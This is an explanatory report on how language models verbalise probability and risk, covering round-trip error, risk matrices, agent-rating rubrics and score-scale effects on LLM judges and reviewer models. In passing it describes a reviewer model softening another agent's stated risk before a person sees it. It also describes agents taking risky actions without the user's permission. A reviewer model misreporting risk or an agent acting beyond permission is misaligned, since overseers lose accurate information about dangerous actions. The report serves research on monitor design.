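| Model | Different numbers returned (k) | Smallest possible error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
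| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The calculated smallest possible error is probably too low for most models, because k, like any count of distinct scores, overstates how finely a model uses the scale. The strongest models are therefore closer to their limit than the table suggests. GPT-5.4's error was only about 5 points after turning a number into words and back, even though its phrases translated back into just nine numbers.

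The last four models in the table did worse than a model that always returned 50. Their answers could still be better than chance, because always returning 50 avoids very large errors, whereas a model that returns 5 or 95 can miss by 90 points when it gets the direction wrong. Petridis and colleagues therefore shuffled each model's returned numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times to see how often chance alone would do as well. Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4-nano clearly did better than chance. Llama3-8B passed a less strict version of the test but not the strictest one, and Mistral-7B failed both. The "small subset" of models that the paper says can't be told from chance therefore consists of Mistral-7B and, less clearly, Llama3-8B.

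Larger models usually had smaller errors than smaller models from the same family, although Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse (6.6 points) than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (6.0). The error was 4.6 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4-nano. For Gemma 4, it was 7.6 for the 26B version and 20.7 for the 8B version. A developer who uses a very small model as the reviewer to save money may therefore get words that don't match that model's own numbers. GPT-5.4-nano seems to have trouble mainly with reading words, since it chose them about as consistently as most models did.

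A small error shows only that a model uses words consistently. A model that always wrote "likely" for 20 and always read "likely" as 20 would have no error, but it would mislead human readers. The test also gives the model the probability to put into words, whereas a model reviewing a command has to choose the word from its own assessment.

### Whether "very likely" means "uncertain"

Duan and colleagues studied the words models choose for their own answers. They told seven models to answer questions conversationally and to include expressions of uncertainty from their list of 115. The questions came from six collections covering math, medicine, science and general knowledge. They compared the expressions in each answer with whether the answer was right.

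The researchers first gave each expression the number people assign to it, so an answer containing "very likely" counted as 85% confident. These numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K math problems, where the AUROC was 0.41 (chance is 0.5), so its wrong answers tended to be worded more confidently than its right ones.

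Next, they used a program to find the number for each expression that best predicted whether that model's answers were right. The program learned from 300 questions per collection, with a small penalty for giving similarly spelled phrases very different numbers. This is an odd choice because the list contains both "likely" and "unlikely", which are spelled alike but have opposite meanings. The fitted numbers raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the math problems to about 0.6. The table compares some of GPT-4o's fitted numbers on SciQ's science questions with the human figures.

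| Expression | Human figure | Figure fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Confident | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o gives "very likely" a low probability, and that tables of the numbers people assign to probability words don't transfer to language models. If they are right, their result would contradict Petridis and colleagues, who found that models rank these words in the same order as people do.

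The fitted figures are probably not probabilities, though. The lowest is exactly 0, the highest is exactly 1, and all the others are multiples of 1/31, such as 0.355 (11/31) and 0.839 (26/31). This pattern would arise if the original figures, rounded to two decimals, had covered a range of 0.31 and the researchers had then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If the original figures ran from 0.60 to 0.91, for example, "very likely" would have been 0.71. Rescaling doesn't affect the order, so answers with "very likely" still seem to have been right less often than answers with "I think". But the 0 for "likely" doesn't mean that every answer with that word was wrong.

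Even without the stretching, the figures would measure how often GPT-4o was right when it used an expression, which is different from what it takes the expression to mean. In Dai and Wang's experiment, GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time when it reported a confidence of 95. This is because GPT-5.2 was overconfident, not because it takes 95 to mean 85. A model that writes "very likely" on answers that are often wrong may be overconfident in the same way.

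The instructions may have weakened the link further. They required expressions of uncertainty in every answer, so a model had to pick some from the list even when its confidence in an arithmetic result was high. Its choice may have depended more on which expressions sounded natural than on its level of confidence.

The two studies are compatible because Petridis and colleagues tested how models interpret probability words, while Duan and colleagues tested how models use them. Both tested GPT-4o. Its round-trip error was 7.1 points, so the numbers it assigns to its phrases are fairly stable, but its phrases were a poor guide to whether its answers were right. Duan and colleagues also report that models use words like "possible" with less uncertainty than people do, which is the same direction that Petridis and colleagues found.

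For someone relying on a reviewer's probability words, how the model has used a word matters more than the number it gives when asked what the word means. If a model calls a disaster "unlikely" before each of 100 commands and 30 of them cause one, its "unlikely" has stood for 30%. A developer could use past outcomes to build a table of the figure each word has stood for, and the table might work for more than one model. When Duan and colleagues fitted the figures to one model's science answers and applied them to another's, the AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72.

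### When the model doubts the statement

A model may also have to interpret someone else's probability words. If an agent says a server is "probably" a test machine, a model reviewing its work has to work out how sure the agent is. Belem and colleagues tested this in ten models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini. They gave each model statements like "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked for the probability from Maria's point of view.

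When nobody could know whether the statement was true, as with the boss's pets, seven of the ten models matched the usual human answers better than the average person did. Their answers also varied less than people's.

The researchers then used easy trivia, half of it true and half false. The question was what the speaker believed, so the speaker's word should have received the same number whether the statement was true or false. But the six best models gave numbers that averaged 7.0 points lower for false statements. People's numbers also shifted, but much less. The gap depended on the word, and for "possible" it reached 49.5 points. The model's own estimate of whether the statement is true seems to affect its number most when the word has no settled meaning.

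The effect also appeared on 400 further statements from school science, where nine of the ten models showed a significant gap and Llama3-70B's was 17.3 points. It remained when Belem and colleagues used the models' probabilities for the possible numbers instead of just the most probable number, with a gap of about 11 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4 and 28 for ChatGPT.

The same tendency can change a summary. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies, each of which found its conclusion "probable". For the study attributing climate change to human activity, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. For the study linking vaccines to autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link".

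This report leaves open whether newer models still do this. The results of Petridis and colleagues can't answer the question, because they showed the models each word on its own, not in a statement that could be plausible or implausible.

In a risk check, the habit is sometimes appropriate. If the agent calls a server "probably" a test machine but the reviewer has seen a configuration file that points to live customer data, the reviewer should rate the risk by the file. The habit is harmful when one model reports another's estimate to a person. If a reviewer that rates the server as safe changes the agent's "possibly live" to "very unlikely to be live", the person never learns how high the agent rated the risk.

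### Labels and numbers for the same answers

If a model's words and numbers carried the same information, developers could use either and convert between them. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and then rate their confidence in each answer twice, in separate requests. One rating used ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the other was a whole number from 0 to 100. The models replied without written reasoning and at temperature 0, so random word choice can't explain any disagreement between the two ratings.

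The table shows how well the ratings agreed and how well each one separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure of agreement is a rank correlation, which is 1 if both ratings put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, and the MMLU-Pro questions used here are science and math problems.

| Questions | Model | Correlation of labels and numbers | AUROC of labels | AUROC of numbers |
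|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

These correlations are low, given that the same model produced both ratings for the same answer. Clustering explains part of this, because two sets of ratings can't agree closely on an order when most of the ratings are tied. Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro is the extreme case, with 98.6% of its valid numbers at 100. Its labels for the same questions still separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than chance (AUROC 0.64), so the model had information about its errors that was missing from its numbers.

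The models in Kumaran seem to have made partly different assessments when asked for a label than when asked for a number. Different ideas of what the words mean are an unlikely cause, because Kumaran printed a range beside each label, such as 0.9–1.0 for "Almost certain". Converting labels to numbers with a better table would not remove the difference.

The better format depended on the model. Qwen's numbers predicted correctness better than its labels on both sets of questions, while the labels did better for both Gemma models on MMLU-Pro. The differences were larger when Kumaran later showed each model its answer and asked whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's labels predicted this choice with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for its numbers, while Qwen's labels had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for its numbers.

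In most of these comparisons, both kinds of rating predicted the model's later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is closer to a readiness to stand by an answer than to an estimate of its correctness. Similarly, when an agent labels the risk of its own command "low", the label could reflect its readiness to go ahead more than the danger, but Kumaran's experiments did not include actions. Labels from four models that reason before answering showed the same pattern. Those models gave no numbers, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning brings a model's labels and numbers closer together.

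## Risk labels that combine likelihood and harm

"Unlikely" describes only the chance that something happens, so a developer can try to attach a percentage to it. "Low risk" is harder to turn into a number because "risk" has several meanings. Those listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include the probability of an unwanted event, and that probability multiplied by the size of the harm. In ordinary speech, "low risk" can also mean that the harm would be minor, however likely it is.

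Suppose an agent is considering two actions. Restarting a paid computing job has a 50% chance of wasting $100. Deleting an old folder has a 0.5% chance of destroying files that would cost $10,000 to replace. The expected loss, which is the average loss over many such actions, is the same for both:

0.5 × $100 = $50

0.005 × $10,000 = $50

| What "low" refers to | Restart the job | Delete the folder |
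|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | Not low (50%) | Low (0.5%) |
| Size of the harm | Low ($100) | Not low ($10,000) |
| Expected loss | $50 | $50, so both actions get the same label |

Two models could assess every fact about these actions the same way and still give them opposite labels. A person who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether it means that harm is unlikely or that the harm would be small. OpenHands defines its labels by security impact, which suggests the size of the harm, but a model may still lower the label when the harm is unlikely.

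### How severity changes the meaning of "unlikely"

Even when people describe only how likely an event is, they tend to use stronger words if the event is more harmful. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag (2003) surveyed 152 science students at Boston University. Half of them played television forecasters and described a 10% chance with one of seven phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses. Some were describing the chance of a hurricane hitting land near Boston, and others the chance of early snow flurries. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both events, but the students chose stronger phrases, such as "medium likelihood", more often for the hurricane.

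The other half played viewers who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a probability range. Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

Patt and Schrag think these results are complementary, because speakers exaggerate the chance of serious events and listeners expect this and adjust for it. An IPCC author who follows the official definitions can't exaggerate, but readers may keep adjusting and so underestimate the chance of the most harmful outcomes. A developer who defines "unlikely" as 10–33% in a reviewer's instructions could cause the same misunderstanding if the people reading its warnings don't know the definition.

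The viewers' answers could also reflect base rates, meaning how often each kind of event happens. People take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, professional weather forecasters read statements about medical cases and took words such as "possible" and "usually" to mean higher probabilities when the event was more common. Base rates can also affect which words people choose for a known probability. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment in which people read that a traveler had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. They tended to call this "somewhat unlikely" if the destination was Calcutta and "quite unlikely" if it was Honolulu.

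Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, separated the effect of a condition's severity from the effect of its base rate. People estimated the probability a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. At first they gave lower estimates for more serious conditions, probably because they assumed these were rarer. After learning that the conditions were equally common, they gave higher estimates as severity increased, but the estimates fell again for life-threatening conditions.

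*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* summarizes another experiment, in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. The suggested reason is that people expect speakers to soften bad news.

No single correction for severity would fit all these results. A person who reads that a command is "unlikely" to destroy customer records might infer a lower probability than the word usually suggests if they suspect exaggeration, or a higher one if they suspect tact. These experiments tested only people, and Petridis and colleagues showed their models each word without an event, so it's unclear whether models make similar adjustments.

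### Cox's argument against risk matrices

Many organizations rate likelihood and severity separately and then look up the overall risk in a grid called a risk matrix. The simplest grid has two levels for each. Two low ratings give low risk, two high ratings give high risk, and one of each gives medium risk.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that these matrices can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, less than 10% in some cases.

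In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) restate Cox's example of a reversal. Chance and severity both run from 0 to 1, and more likely harms are milder, according to the rule

chance = z − severity

The table below applies this rule to invented actions. It uses z = 0.75, and a severity of 1 represents a loss of $10,000. Values below 0.5 count as low and values above 0.5 count as high.

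| Action | Chance | Harm | Expected loss | Rating from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a shared settings file | 0.40 | $3,500 | $1,400 | Low |
| Install an untested update | 0.65 | $1,000 | $650 | Medium |
| Delete an archive that has a backup | 0.05 | $7,000 | $350 | Medium |

The action with the lowest rating has the largest expected loss. Expected loss is chance times severity, and when two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. The worst actions under this rule therefore have middling chance and severity. Both values are then below 0.5, so the grid rates the action low. Someone who dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than someone who picked at random.

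The reversal is this complete only if chance and severity follow the rule closely and z is between 0.5 and 1. All actions rate low if z is smaller, and none do if z is larger. If chance and severity were unrelated and spread evenly over the grid, a random medium action would have a smaller expected loss than a random low one about 17% of the time. But chance and severity often have some negative relationship, because people take more precautions against the worst harms, which makes them rarer. For example, a company is more likely to back up its customer database than a build folder.

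Vatanpour and colleagues looked for reversals in real data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They used Canadian estimates of how common each infection was and assigned the severities themselves, in powers of ten. More severe infections tended to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The "low" label covered a thousandfold range of risks, from 0.003 to 3, but every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection rated low.

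Vatanpour and colleagues found reversals only when they added four artificial cases based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these cases were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated low. They conclude that organizations can keep using risk matrices to inform decisions, but shouldn't let the ratings determine those decisions.

A scale with too broad a top frequency level can also rank the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the size of a single spill decides the result, and the first leak is rated medium and the second high. But in a week the small spills add up to 5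 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds. A reviewer that rates each request on its own could make the same mistake with an agent that sends a cheap paid request every few seconds.

A better grid can prevent the worst reversals. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains Cox's rules for designing one. Every risk rated high must be larger than every risk rated low, and a small increase in chance and severity must not move a case straight from low to high. Cases with similar expected losses should also get the same rating as far as possible, at least at the extremes. Only one three-by-three grid with three ratings satisfies all these rules:

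| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Low | Medium | High |
| Medium likelihood | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Low likelihood | Low | Low | Low |

If this grid's cutoffs are at one third and two thirds, a 30% chance of the greatest possible loss counts as low risk. Some medium cases still have smaller expected losses than some low ones, because cases with equal expected loss lie along a curve and the cells have straight edges. Many published grids don't meet even these standards. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, most of the papers in one review colored their grids inconsistently, for example by marking some cells red that were less risky than yellow ones.

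The reversals Cox describes are errors only if expected loss is the right measure of risk. A company that can absorb many losses of $100 but would close after losing $10,000 has good reason to rate the rare, large loss higher. The thousandfold range under one label is a problem whether or not expected loss is the right measure.

Krisper recommends replacing the labels with numerical estimates of chance and harm, including a range for each. Clustering could limit the benefit when a language model makes the estimates. A whole-number percentage can't express a 0.5% chance, and if a model wrote 5% instead for the folder deletion, the expected loss would rise from $50 to $500.

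### Two rubrics for rating agents

Researchers who study agents use similar grids. For *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the actions of other models in simulated tasks, such as sending emails or transferring money. Higher scores mean safer actions. An action with almost no chance of harm scores 3, and the other scores form a two-by-two grid:

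| | Mild harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 2 | 1 |
| Likely | 1 | 0 |

A harm is "likely" if it would occur in common situations and "possible" if it would occur only in rare ones. Mild harms are small and often reversible, such as deleting an unimportant email. Severe harms include irreversible damage, leaks of confidential information and losses above $1,000.

Giving "likely mild" and "possible severe" the same score assumes that a rise in severity matters exactly as much as a rise in likelihood. If the score is supposed to reflect expected loss, the assumption holds when

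likely chance × mild harm = possible chance × severe harm

Restarting the computing job is a likely mild harm, and deleting the old folder is a possible severe one. Both score 1 and have an expected loss of $50, so they fit this equation. But severe harm has no upper limit, so a 0.5% chance of losing $1 million also scores 1, although its expected loss is $5,000.

The shared score is useful when a model isn't sure which outcome to rate. For example, a model might have to rate the deletion of a database that is probably a test copy but might hold live customer records. The score is 1 whether the model rates the usual outcome, as a likely mild harm, or the worst one, as a possible severe harm.

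The tie didn't affect the pass rates in Tang and colleagues' study, because an agent passed only with a score of 3. But in a live system, a developer who used the score to stop every possible severe harm would also have to stop every likely mild one, such as the deletion of unimportant emails.

The rubric also mixes how dangerous an action is with whether the user permitted it, as the early Codex score did. Scores of 0 to 2 apply to risky actions that the agent took without asking the user. A destructive action that the user had approved doesn't clearly fit any label.

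Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, left likelihood out. They built a test for models that plan the actions of household robots, with 41 kinds of hazard, such as wiping a hot stove burner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each rated the severity of every hazard from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the two ratings and converted the result to a label:

| Label | Scores from | Width of the range |
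|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 3 points |
| Moderate | 4 | 3 points |
| High | 7 | 1.5 points |
| Severe | 8.5 | 1.5 points |

Farag and colleagues narrowed the upper ranges to match the distribution of the scores and to distinguish better between extreme hazards. The labels therefore depend on which hazards were in the set. If the set had contained milder hazards, the same reasoning might have led to different cutoffs, and the hot burner could have received a different label even though it was just as dangerous.

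The conversion is also sensitive to small differences in the models' ratings. If both models write whole numbers, two ratings of 8 make a hazard "high", while an 8 and a 9 make it "severe". A model that tends to write 8 rather than 9, whatever the hazard, could therefore change the label.

The checks that Farag and colleagues ran support the order of the hazards more than the position of the cutoffs. The two models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94, but it would be just as high if one model had rated every hazard a point higher, which could change some labels. The researchers also showed three colleagues 30 pairs of hazards with different labels and asked which hazard in each pair was worse. The majority agreed with the labels in 28 pairs. GPT-5.2 agreed in 84% of all such pairs. These comparisons don't show whether people would call a hazard with a score of 7 "high".

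Tang and colleagues' rubric gives the restart and the deletion the same score, while a rating of severity alone would put the deletion well above the restart. A model that followed both sets of instructions perfectly could therefore produce ratings that appear to contradict each other.

### Comparing a model's risk labels with its numbers

None of the experiments described so far had a model give both a risk label and a freely chosen number for the same action, so none tests whether a model's own risk labels and numbers agree. Tang and colleagues' evaluator writes both, but the label determines the number. Farag and colleagues calculate their labels from the numbers. Kumaran asked for labels and numbers separately, but both described confidence in answers, not the risk of actions.

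In such a test, a model would label each of several hundred actions "low", "medium" or "high" and, in separate requests, rate the same actions from 0 to 100. The requests need to be separate because a model that has just written "medium" may produce a number to match. The early Codex reviewer gave its label and score in one answer, so close agreement between them would have been weak evidence of consistency.

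The researchers would then measure how far the numbers under neighboring labels overlap. Suppose four actions with the label "low" have scores of 5, 10, 20 and 20, and three with the label "medium" have scores of 20, 40 and 60. The AUROC calculation works here too, with "medium" and "low" in place of dangerous and benign. The medium action has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs and ties in the other two, which gives

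(10 + 1) / 12 ≈ 0.92

A result of 1 would mean no overlap. Researchers should calculate the figure separately for each model. If one model uses "medium" for 20 to 50 and another uses it for 50 to 80, each may be consistent, but combining their scores would create an overlap.

Some overlap would occur even if labels and numbers came from the same judgment, because a model may give a different number when asked again. To estimate how much, researchers could ask for the numbers twice, sort the first set into low, medium and high in the same proportions as the model's real labels, and measure how much the second set overlaps across those groups. More overlap under the real labels would suggest that asking for a word changes the rating.

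Both requests must describe the action in the same way, because the description can change a model's assessment. When Tang and colleagues gave models short summaries of risky actions, the models recognized more than 98% of them as risky. With full records of the same actions, the average fell to 78.2%. The test included no safe actions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

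The test also needs many actions near the borders between labels. A set containing only folder listings and deletions of live databases would probably show almost no overlap, because the cases are so far apart. The set should include pairs like the restart and the deletion, where one action is more likely to go wrong but the other would do more harm. If the overlap came mainly from such pairs, the model might be basing its labels on the size of the harm and its numbers on the expected loss. A clearer definition of risk in the prompt could fix that. If the overlap were just as large among actions with similar chances and similar harms, a definition would probably help less.

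## How changing the scale changes the scores

Suppose a reviewer model rates commands from 1 to 5, and the software stops those rated 4 or higher. The developer switches to a 0–100 scale and wants to keep the same policy. The usual way to convert a score is

rescaled score = (score − lowest number) / (highest number − lowest number)

Converting a threshold of 4 on a 1–5 scale to a 0–100 scale gives (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75, so the new threshold would be 75. This works only if the model gives about 75 to a command it would have rated 4 on the old scale. Several experiments from 2026 changed the scale and kept the cases the same. None had models rate agents' actions, but two included ratings of how toxic a text is, which is closer to risk than essay quality or confidence.

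### Why 0–5 was both the best scale and the worst

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six public test sets and included summaries, moral choices, pairs of similar sentences and toxic remarks. The researchers averaged the people's and the models' scores separately for each item, then measured how well the two sets of averages agreed.

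They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical. If the models scored every item 20 points lower than the people did, a rank correlation would still be perfect, but the ICC would fall.

| Scale | ICC, all items | Average gap, as a share of the range | ICC, toxicity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.862 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.832 |
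| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.834 |

The 0–5 scale had the highest ICC on four of the six test sets. The 0–100 scale was best for sentence similarity, and 0–10 was best for answers to general questions. The overall difference between 0–5 and 0–100 was only 0.013, and each test set had only 25 items, so the evidence that 0–5 is better than 0–100 is weak.

The poor result for 0–10 may be partly due to the human raters, who also rated the items separately on each scale. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women barely changed. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on 0–5. From 0–5 to 0–10, the models' agreement with the men fell by 0.088 and their agreement with the women fell by 0.026.

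Dai and Wang reached the opposite conclusion about the 0–5 scale when models rated their confidence in their own answers. They tested five scales on their six main models and the older Llama-3-8B. The efficiency score in the table measures how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the seven models.

| Scale | Nominal levels | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 0.70 |
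| 0–10 | 11 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 21 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 51 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 0.76 |

Every model did best on 0–20 and worst on 0–5. The gain from replacing 0–100 with 0–20 ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B and was statistically significant for each model. The share of questions the models answered correctly changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the scale mainly affected the ratings.

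The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues tested whether models give the same numbers as people, while Dai and Wang tested whether right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones. A model that gives every right answer a 3 and every wrong answer a 2 would separate them perfectly but agree poorly with people who give them 5 and 0.

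The 0–5 scales also differed. Li and colleagues allowed fractions such as 3.7, so their experiment varied the range of numbers without limiting the number of levels. Dai and Wang required whole numbers, so a model on their 0–5 scale had only six possible answers. Dai and Wang's result is therefore better evidence of how the number of levels affects scores.

The 0–20 scale produced more effective levels than the 0–100 scale. On the MMLU questions, the entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings rose from 1.48 bits (a D1 of about 2.8) on the 0–100 scale to 2.85 bits (about 7.2) on the 0–20 scale. LLaMA-4-Maverick's D1 rose from about 3.9 to 8.1. GPT-5.2 still favored multiples of 5, which made up 61% of its ratings on the 0–20 scale. The ratings on the 0–20 scale also separated right answers from wrong ones better, which more levels do not always do.

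### Whether the cutoffs favor some scales

To calculate their efficiency score, Dai and Wang rescaled the ratings to a range of 0 to 1 and counted those above a fixed cutoff, either 0.9 or 0.95, as high confidence and the rest as low. The cutoff resembles a threshold in a risk check. The share of right answers rated above it corresponds to the detection rate, and the share of wrong answers rated above it corresponds to the false alarm rate.

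The sensitivity is then

sensitivity = z(share of right answers above the cutoff) − z(share of wrong answers above the cutoff)

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are above the cutoff, the sensitivity is 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.36. To get the efficiency, they divide this by a second figure, which the paper defines with the same formula at a different cutoff.

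The same cutoff divides different scales in different places:

| Scale | Ratings above 0.9 | Ratings above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

On the two shortest scales, only the top rating counts as high. On the 0–5 scale, a model with 90% confidence in an answer has to rate it either 4, the same as answers at 80%, or 5, the same as answers at 100%. The calculation also ignores differences between ratings below the top one, so a model would get no credit for rating its wrong answers 1 and its less certain right answers 4.

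If the ratings of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, the sensitivity would be the same at any cutoff. Ratings that pile up on a few numbers don't follow bell curves, so the sensitivity can change with the cutoff. The low efficiency of the 0–5 scale may therefore come partly from how the researchers measured it.

The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is fairer. At a cutoff of 0.9, the passing ratings are 19 and 20 on the shorter scale and mostly their equivalents, 95 and 100, on the longer one. At 0.95, only 20 passes on the shorter scale, and the passing ratings on the longer one are mostly 100. So the cutoff gives 0–20 no obvious advantage.

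A more serious doubt is whether the sensitivity figures are correct. On MMLU, Gemini answered 82% of the questions correctly. It rated 66.1% of its answers 100, and 83% of those were right. So it gave 100 to about 67% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.1 if only 100 counts as high. Dai and Wang report 1.48. The lower cutoff could produce a figure that large only if the answers Gemini rated 91 to 99 were almost always right, which would make them much more accurate than the ones it rated 100.

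The same kind of conflict appears in Gemini's AUROC on the 0–100 scale. AUROC uses every level and needs no cutoff, so it would help to have one for each of the other scales, but the paper gives none.

The reported advantage of 0–20 held on all three sets of questions, at all three temperatures tested, and when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to act as a careful forecaster or swapped the meanings of the scale's two ends. GPT-5.2's gain was 0.03 in each of those variations. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was also smallest on 0–20 for every main model, falling from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2. These results make 0–20 worth trying, but they don't establish it as the best scale for risk.

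### Toxicity on four scales

Toxicity ratings resemble risk scores more closely than confidence ratings do. Toxicity and risk scales both run upward from none, and in both cases the rater judges something other than its own work. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) tested ten reasoning models on 521 sentences that ranged from harmless to hateful. Fifteen people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The models rated the sentences on four scales, with three prompt versions per scale.

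The researchers converted all the scores to the 1–7 range. In the table, the average offset is the typical distance between a model's overall average and the people's, whether the model's is higher or lower. The average error is the typical distance between a model's score and the people's for a single sentence.

| Scale | Average offset in points | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
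| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The first two scales each have seven levels, so the number of levels can't explain the difference in results. The models rated toxicity too high on the scale from −3 to 3. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treated 0 as neutral, although on this scale 0 is the midpoint between harmless and very toxic.

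If a model gives a harmless sentence 0 instead of −3, the converted score is 4 instead of 1. A model that made this mistake on one sentence in ten, and had no other bias, would have an average offset of 0.3, which is about what the researchers found. The problem did not affect sentiment ratings, where neutral is in the middle of the scale, and the average offset there was 0.08 on both seven-level scales.

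The result matters for any scale whose numbers already mean something, even though a developer is unlikely to rate risk from −3 to 3. A harmless command should get the number that people would naturally use for no risk.

The finer scales had slightly smaller errors, but rounding could explain most of the difference between 0.61 and 0.54, so this doesn't show that models judge better on them. The human averages include values such as 3.4, which a model can't give on a whole-number scale. If those averages were spread evenly between whole numbers, even a perfect rater on the 1–7 scale would be off by a quarter of a point on average.

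Excluding the −3 to 3 scale, switching scales changed a model's mean toxicity score by an average of only 0.07 points, or about 1% of the range. Switching models changed the mean score by 0.15 points. Li and colleagues also found that each model's toxicity scores agreed closely across the 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.91 to 0.97.

For the same comparison on answers to general questions, the figure ranged from 0.48 for the small model Mistral-7B to 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B. The models ran at temperature 1, so some of those differences would have appeared even if the models had used the same scale three times. Even so, the choice of scale seems to matter less when the thing being measured is well defined. "How toxic is this?" is clearer than "How good is this answer?", and a question about risk could be as clear as either one, depending on how the prompt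 defines risk.

### Ranges that end on an unusual number

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) tested thirteen ranges, from ordinary ones such as 0–10 to odd ones such as 0.74–1.48. GPT-5-mini rated 2,284 of its own answers to math, science, programming and general requests. The researchers rescaled every score to 0–100 and compared it with the same answer's score on a 0–5 scale.

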